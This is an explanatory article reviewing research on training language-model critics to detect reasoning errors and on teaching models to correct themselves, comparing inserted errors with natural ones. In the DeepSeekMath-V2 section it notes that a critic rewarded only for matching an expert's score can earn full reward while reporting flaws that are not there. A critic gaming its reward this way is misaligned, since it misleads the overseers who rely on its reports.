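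These errors don't always change the answer. While comparing several scores, Qwen3-8B gave one as 0.704, the value in the next column, instead of 0.714. It was comparing that score with 0.763, so its conclusion was still right.

The critic receives the table, the question and a segment of a model's answer, and decides whether the segment contains such an error. Reasoning models write long answers, so the researchers split them at each "Wait", a word these models often write before rechecking something.

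### Natural errors and four rules

Both critics started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, and both learned from Qwen3-8B's answers to questions about Wikipedia tables, from a dataset called WTQ. For one critic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the segments of these answers, so the errors were natural. For the other, the researchers took answers that had reached the right result and inserted errors with four rules. Applied to a correct answer about the medals, the rules might work like this:

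| Rule | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Mix up rows | Swap Sweden's 4 silver medals with Finland's 3 |
| Mix up columns | Swap Sweden's 4 silver medals with its 2 gold ones |
| Remove a row | Delete Sweden from the table |
| Remove a listed row | Keep the table, but delete Sweden from the answer's list of silver medals |

The researchers then had Qwen3-8B answer the question three more times and kept the inserted error only if the final answer changed. This check, like the solver's in the mathematics contest, leaves out errors such as the misquoted 0.704.

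The rules produce errors quite similar in type to natural ones, since models do read the wrong column and skip rows. But natural and inserted errors differ in how the rest of the answer fits them. A model that misreads 7 as a silver count then names the Soviet Union, so its conclusion is consistent with its mistake. The first three rules apparently change the table and leave the answer alone, so the reasoning is sound for the original table but doesn't match the altered one.

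An edited table can also contain traces of the edit. After the swap between Sweden and Finland, Finland has 3 gold medals, 4 silver and 1 bronze, but its row still gives a total of 7. A critic could learn to look for totals that don't add up, which would be useless on real tables.

### Two stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning first taught the critic for natural errors to imitate Sonnet's judgments of 2,000 segments, half of which contained errors. The researchers added this stage because a model that started with reinforcement learning produced malformed verdicts.

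The reinforcement learning used another 5,712 segments and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The critic judges the same segment eight times, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If six verdicts are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.75. The training then makes the right verdicts somewhat more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a larger adjustment for each wrong attempt because its reward is further from the average. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, the critic learns nothing from that segment. As in the mathematics contest, the reward depends only on the verdict.

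### Results on 3,600 segments

The test used answers by Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama 4 Scout to questions from the datasets WTQ, TableBench and FinQA, the last of which has tables from financial reports. The researchers took 400 segments from each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, half with natural errors and half with no errors.

Before training, the critic had an F1 of 69.51%. Training on natural errors raised it to 78.16% and improved it for every combination of model and dataset. Training on inserted errors helped when the test used the same model or dataset as the training. But it made the critic worse on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout, which does not write out long reasoning first. The researchers suspect that the critic had learned peculiarities of the inserted errors.

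Both critics were trained on one model's answers to questions from one dataset, so the test involved the same change of model and subject for both, but only the critic trained on inserted errors got worse.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because half the segments contain errors. A critic that flagged every segment would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%, and the untrained critic scored barely higher than that.

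A critic's F1 can also fall when the critic becomes more useful. If it caught half the errors and wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound segments, its F1 would be 64.5%, lower than the score for flagging everything. The critic trained on inserted errors may therefore have become too cautious about flagging errors in unfamiliar answers, rather than worse at telling good segments from bad ones. The researchers compare the critics only by F1, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

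### The same labeller for training and testing

Claude Sonnet 3.7 also labelled the test segments, this time with access to the correct final answers. Three PhD-level annotators checked 100 of its judgments and on average considered 92.67% correct. In the medal example, Sonnet accepted the Soviet Union's 7 silver medals when it had only the table, but caught the mistake when it also had the correct answer. The description of the training data doesn't mention giving Sonnet the answers, so those labels may be less accurate.

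The critic trained on Sonnet's labels may have learned Sonnet's mistakes, and repeating them would raise its test score. If about 7% of the test labels are wrong, a critic that repeated all of those mistakes would gain about 7 percentage points in accuracy from this alone over a critic that made none of them. The real effect is probably smaller, but it could account for some of the advantage of natural errors. It is a weaker explanation for why training on inserted errors made a critic worse, because the untrained critic had not learned from Sonnet either.

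Imitating Sonnet may also have taught the critic how to check a table, regardless of where the errors came from. The researchers do not say whether the critic trained on inserted errors also imitated Sonnet, or how many inserted errors it trained on. They present the rules as a way to rely less on larger models, which suggests that this critic had less help from Sonnet. To measure how much the origin of the errors mattered, the researchers could have Sonnet write judgments of the inserted errors too, and train on equal numbers of each kind.

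A separate test that does not rely on Sonnet's labels supports the critic trained on natural errors. The critic checked each segment of an answer as a model wrote it, and the model rewrote the segments the critic rejected, with a limit of eight attempts. The share of correct final answers rose in all nine combinations, by 0.26 to 6.89 percentage points. The researchers report no such test for the critic trained on inserted errors.

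### Better ways of inserting errors

The comparison shows that four simple rules were a poor substitute for natural errors. It is weak evidence about errors that people or strong models insert with more care. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on peer reviews altered by a language model, and these detectors did improve on reviewers' real errors. To check whether the detectors relied on patterns specific to that model, they had two other models insert the errors in new test sets. The detectors' average F1 for recognising altered reviews changed by only 0.01–0.02.

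Developers can also use a critic's failures to choose further training examples. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a critic to check answers that combine facts from several documents. A language model inserted 7,600 errors into sound chains of reasoning. After a first round of training, they looked for mistakes that the critic kept making, such as confusing similar names or mishandling numerical comparisons, and added 848 examples aimed at them. Other models' accuracy was 2.9 points higher on average with the improved critic's feedback.

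That is a good improvement for a small addition to the training data. But Kwon and colleagues did not test adding 848 more ordinary inserted errors instead, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples mattered. Variety mattered, since leaving out any one of three main categories of error lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the category and the answering model.

### A critic trained on experts' scores

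A developer with enough labelled natural errors doesn't need to insert any. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs without inserting errors. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

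The critic wrote an analysis of each proof, listing any problems, and gave its own score. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

Rewarding a critic for matching an expert's score has the same weakness as rewarding verdicts alone. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A critic that also gives it 0, but reports a division by zero that isn't there, earns the full reward.

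To prevent this, experts also scored the critic's analyses, judging whether the reported problems existed and justified the critic's score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to predict the experts' scores and multiplied the critic's reward by the predicted score. The second model's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Expert ratings would have been better evidence that the analyses improved, because the critic had been trained to raise the second model's scores.

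The drawback of this approach is the expert time it requires. Shao and colleagues don't report the hours or money spent, but they write that labelling took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. They first reduced the work by having the critic write several analyses of each proof, so that experts could check the problems it reported instead of searching for them.

Later they automated the labelling. The critic analyses a proof many times, and the second model votes on whether the reported problems are real. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If the votes confirm none of the reported problems, the proof gets a score of 1. They send other proofs to an expert or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

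Labels based on repeated analyses are better than labels based on a single one. If the critic notices a flaw in 20% of its analyses, the chance that it misses the flaw in all 16 is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But if the critic never notices a flaw, the proof gets full marks no matter how many analyses it runs, and the next round of training teaches it to accept that flaw. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, which suggests that such cases were uncommon.

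A proof-writing model trained using the critic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to the experts who graded it. It used a large amount of computation to do so. A critic can therefore be very useful without being trained on inserted errors, although nobody trained a version on them for comparison.

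A dataset of natural errors can also have too few correct examples. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts annotated about 2,000 model-written proofs, chosen partly because an existing critic was unsure about them. Most contained errors, and a critic trained on them would have rejected too many sound proofs. The researchers therefore had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired versions that strong models accepted. The errors in the dataset stay natural because the edits remove errors rather than insert them. However, the repairs could still leave traces that a critic might learn to recognise.

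### Natural errors labelled by a proof checker

For some proofs, software can do part of the experts' work. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models prove theorems and write each step twice, once in ordinary language and once for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The models never saw Lean's results, and nobody asked them to make mistakes. If a step failed Lean's check for a mathematical reason, the researchers labelled that step and every later one incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

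They trained Qwen3-4B on the ordinary-language steps. For a proof with an error, the reward was

0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps flagged) + 0.3 if the overall verdict was right

If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 7 and the critic flags only steps 8 to 10, it has accepted all six correct steps and flagged three of the four incorrect ones. It therefore scores 0.7 × (1 × 0.75) + 0.3 = 0.825. The first term multiplies the share of correct steps accepted by the share of incorrect steps flagged, so it is zero for a critic that accepts every step or flags every step.

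Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained the same model on PRM800K, the set of model-written steps that people had labelled. Each benchmark below has its own measure of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
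| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench was made by the same process as the new data, so the first row favours that data. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them, since training the same model to solve problems instead of checking proofs made it slightly worse on both.

Many of the steps labeled as errors in the training data are probably correct. Lean can reject a step because of a slip in the formal version, even if the mathematics is right. The researchers used a second model to sort out such cases and dropped the categories where they were most common. But when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 flagged steps from the two largest remaining categories, it judged 26 of them sound.

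PRM800K and LeanPRM both consist of models' attempts at correct mathematics, yet each helped the critic more on some tests than on others. On ProcessBench, the human-labelled steps in PRM800K gave a gain of 8.7 points, and the new proofs in LeanPRM gave almost none. The two datasets differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions, and what counts as an error. A true step can be labelled wrong in LeanPRM if it lacks a justification, but in ProcessBench only if the gap affects whether the solution is valid.

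A critic trained on one model's natural errors can also help with another model's work. Gandhi and colleagues trained a critic only on the work of a coding agent called CWM-32B. With this critic's advice, two other agents resolved more software issues, with gains of 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points. A version trained on two agents' Python work also raised both agents' scores by 2 percentage points on 300 tasks in other programming languages, but that is only six more tasks each, so the gain could be due to chance.

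## A self-correction experiment where inserted errors did not transfer

Even inserted errors that are better than those in the tables may not transfer. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct themselves, which means noticing a mistake while still writing a solution and redoing the step. Their inserter could reproduce nearly all of a small model's own arithmetic mistakes, but transfer was still poor.

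The idea came from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving slowly drifts out of its lane, because nothing in its training shows how to get back. Engineers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back. Wu and colleagues hoped that training on wrong steps would similarly teach a model to correct its reasoning, without the resources that reinforcement learning requires.

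### One step becomes three

Their example is 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds up the results. One of the additions is 9872 + 86380 = 96252, which the inserter replaces with three lines:

| Line in the training example | Does the model train to write it? |
|---|---|
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252. | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252. | Yes |

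The error is a false carry. The leftmost column adds up to 9, and the inserter treated it as 10.

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict every word of an example, which here would teach it to make the mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore left the wrong line out of the loss. For these three lines, the loss is

−log P(admission | wrong line and everything before it) − log P(correct line | admission and everything before it)

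The model still reads the wrong line, since it has to learn what a mistake looks like.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were entirely correct and 20% had one to four errors at random steps. They also trained a second copy of each model on only correct solutions. The paper reports about 100,000 wrong steps in training, but its listed settings (10,000 batches of four solutions) would give only about 20,000.

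Wu and colleagues designed six types of multiplication error after reading mistakes made by Qwen's twin and an older Gemma model. Half the errors they inserted into additions were wrong carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a random number. They adjusted the error frequencies to give the older Gemma model the best final accuracy.

Training on errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma did not improve.

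### How closely the errors matched

To compare inserted and natural errors, Wu and colleagues collected about 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each twin. They cut each solution off just before its first mistake and had the inserter generate 10,000 errors for the next step. The inserter produced the twin's exact mistake at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

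That test is lenient, because an error that the inserter makes only once in 5,000 attempts has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000. A stricter measure is how likely the inserter is to make the exact mistake in a single attempt. That probability was above 15% for 70% of the mistakes with Qwen, but for only 30% of them with Gemma.

Both measures also start at the step where the twin went wrong. They show that the inserter can produce the right error at that step, but in training it inserted errors at random steps, most of which the model could probably have done correctly. An inserter can therefore cover the same errors without matching the contexts where they occur.

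### Recognising natural errors

For the main test, Wu and colleagues gave each trained model a solution that stopped right after its first error, which was either inserted or made naturally by the model's twin. They checked whether the model admitted a mistake in the next line and whether the line after that was correct.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
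|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The fall is steepest in Sudoku, but Wu and colleagues measured how closely the inserted errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so the Sudoku result doesn't show that well-matched errors fail to transfer. Half of the Sudoku errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell before the puzzle determined its number. Qwen's natural mistakes may have been different. The choice of errors did matter, since training on illegal moves alone taught the models no self-correction.

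Gemma's multiplication result is better evidence. The inserter could produce 99.0% of the twin's mistakes, but the trained model recognised only a fifth of them, so covering the errors was not enough. By the stricter measure, however, the inserted errors matched Gemma's mistakes less well than Qwen's, and Gemma's recognition also fell much further. Part of its failure may therefore come from errors that were on the inserter's list but too rare in training. It is hard to say how large that part is with only two models to compare, one of them specialised in mathematics.

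Qwen probably achieved its 10-point gain on Sudoku mostly by making fewer mistakes rather than by fixing them, since it could recognise only 8% of its twin's errors.

### Announcing a mistake and then repeating it

In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones. It had recognised 78% of the natural errors, so it corrected only about half of those it recognised. In some of the paper's examples, the model writes that it has made a mistake and then repeats the same wrong line.

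The paper is inconsistent about how often models repeat the original error when they fail to correct it. It reports that Qwen did so in 25% of its failures, but also that models that recognised an error without correcting it almost always repeated it. Those cases make up 38 of every 60 Qwen failures, or 63%, so the two statements can't both be right.

Making the models' word choice more random did little to help them correct natural errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) suggests this is because a model redoes its work with the same flawed computation that caused the error. In that paper's experiment, asking a model to revise answers that a detector had flagged lowered accuracy by 3%. Even with a perfect detector, revision raised accuracy by only 1%.

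Recognition also seems easier to train than correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used program-generated arithmetic word problems. A model that had seen only correct solutions needed very light fine-tuning to detect errors, but the same kind of fine-tuning on errors followed by corrections did not significantly improve its accuracy. Including those examples in pretraining did improve accuracy, compared with pretraining on the same amount of error-free text. Full fine-tuning also worked when there was enough data.

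Inserted errors can teach self-correction, since the errors that helped in pretraining were inserted. But that case was easy because the inserted errors matched the most common natural mistake in these problems, which is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on. Wu and colleagues' training may also have been too short or come too late. That could explain why their models corrected so few natural errors, but not why Qwen corrected nearly all the inserted errors in multiplication.

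### Same error, different context

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on context in ways that even a nearly complete list of errors does not capture. They do not specify the mechanism, but the example above suggests one.

Suppose a model can add 9872 and 86380 correctly. An inserted answer of 106252 conflicts with the answer the model would have given, and the model can learn to report a mistake whenever there is such a conflict. If a model gets 106252 by itself, there is no conflict, even though the inserter also produces this error. If the model does report a mistake, its next attempt will probably be 106252 again.

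A car that is half a metre too far left has to be steered right, whether it drifted there or an engineer put it there. But when a model makes an arithmetic mistake, whatever caused the mistake still affects the model when it tries to correct it.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) similarly argues that if a model always writes the word it rates most likely, its confidence can't reveal an error, because that confidence is by definition highest for the answer it chose. The paper proposes that models also have a second, partly independent signal of whether an answer is right. Ye and colleagues found something like this inside their models. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but it detected only about 60% of the cases where the model had just made a mistake, so the model's own errors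 were again the hardest to detect.

Wu and colleagues could test the conflict explanation by checking whether their models recognised mainly the natural errors that they had given a low probability. This is possible because the natural errors came from the twin, and the trained model would sometimes have done the step correctly.

A simpler explanation is that natural errors occur at harder steps. Correcting one means redoing an addition that a nearly identical model has just got wrong, while inserted errors usually fall on easy additions. This could explain much of Qwen's fall from 99% to 40%. Inserting errors at the steps where the other model failed would separate the effect of a step's difficulty from the effect of the error's origin. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to insert errors and saw no improvement, but they don't say whether any of these targeted difficult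 steps.

They first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku because checking a move only requires looking at the row, column and box, while finding one requires a search. Qwen also failed on Sudoku, despite recognising 94% of inserted errors, so difficulty in checking is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Training on a model's own errors

Earlier research at Google DeepMind found that even training on a model's own mistakes can fail, though this should work better if context is what matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Gemini model on its own wrong answers paired with correct ones. The model got steadily better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training had changed the model, and so presumably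 the mistakes it made. The best of these supervised versions gained only 1.8 percentage points between its first and second attempts.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. Before training, the Gemini model's second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. After reinforcement learning, they were about 4.4 points more accurate, an improvement of 15.6 points.

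Several experiments from 2026 suggest that supervised training can work too. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to Wu and colleagues' experiment. It also used 4×4 Sudoku, but with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The model tried to solve puzzles, a program identified the invalid moves, and the model then trained on its own failed attempts and on correct solutions. It solved 82% of puzzles of mixed difficulty, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions only. On the hardest puzzles, it solved 66%, compared with 48%.

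This model also had more help after a mistake. When it chose to go back to an earlier step, the system deleted the failed moves and added a short note about what had gone wrong. The model could then no longer copy the wrong move, and it could use the note to see what to avoid. Wu and colleagues had suggested that supervised training would need either the model's own errors or richer information that pushes it to try something else, and this system had both. The models solved fewer puzzles without the notes. Extra training on failures made the model better at choosing where to go back to but usually made it solve fewer puzzles, so finding the mistake did not guarantee a better next move.

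In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the first half of each of a model's failed solutions and had the model continue from there until it found the right answer. They then trained it on the successful continuations. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on an equal number of ordinary correct solutions. They did not check that the mistake was in the first half. The failed solutions probably also came from harder problems, which could account for some of the advantage.

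In a small experiment from *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) located errors in two Qwen3 models' solutions and trained the models on verified corrections that started from those errors. The models got better at predicting corrections but no better at making them. This is weak evidence against training on natural errors, because the test had only 20 to 25 questions for each model and the untrained models already scored 86–92% on them. The result does show that matching the context may not be enough.

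In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. They prove that supervised training on the shortest correct paths does not teach a model to back out of dead ends efficiently, while reinforcement learning can. Supervised training on solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning does teach this, so in this simplified setting the failure comes from the examples rather than from supervised training itself.

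### Reviewing someone else's answer

A critic usually has an easier job than Wu and colleagues' models because it reviews an answer that something else wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* tested 14 open models without special reasoning training. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could identify when the same errors came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures.

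The blind spot can't explain the gap between inserted and natural errors in Wu and colleagues' test, because both kinds appeared in a solution the model was continuing. But the same models might have recognised more than 20% or 8% of the natural errors if asked to review them as another model's work.

A critic also gets a more useful signal from a conflict with its own answer. If the critic can do a step that the other model got wrong, the conflict reveals a natural error just as well as an inserted one. This fails when the two models share a weakness, as Codex and its reviewer may.

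The three models were also very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, though larger models have similar difficulties. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters to state their confidence after each step. When they made their first error, they still reported an average confidence of 95.1–99.9%. They corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more errors when an inserted note gave the confidence as 10% than when it gave it as 95%. Theron concludes that the obstacle to self-correction is detecting errors. But even when told to rethink, the best model corrected only 38.5% of its errors, so detection can't be the only obstacle.

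Models can also recover from an error without being able to point it out, as a critic must. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models a worked solution and a partial attempt that contained a mistake. The models reached a valid solution 74.5–88.5% of the time. When asked whether such attempts were correct so far, they flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the faulty ones, even though they had the worked solution.

Wu and colleagues also used only supervised training, while the critic in the mathematics contest, which did improve on natural errors, had reinforcement learning as well. That critic had to judge correct steps as well as wrong ones. Every solution in Wu and colleagues' recognition test ended in an error, so a model that announced a mistake after every line would have had a recognition rate of 100%.
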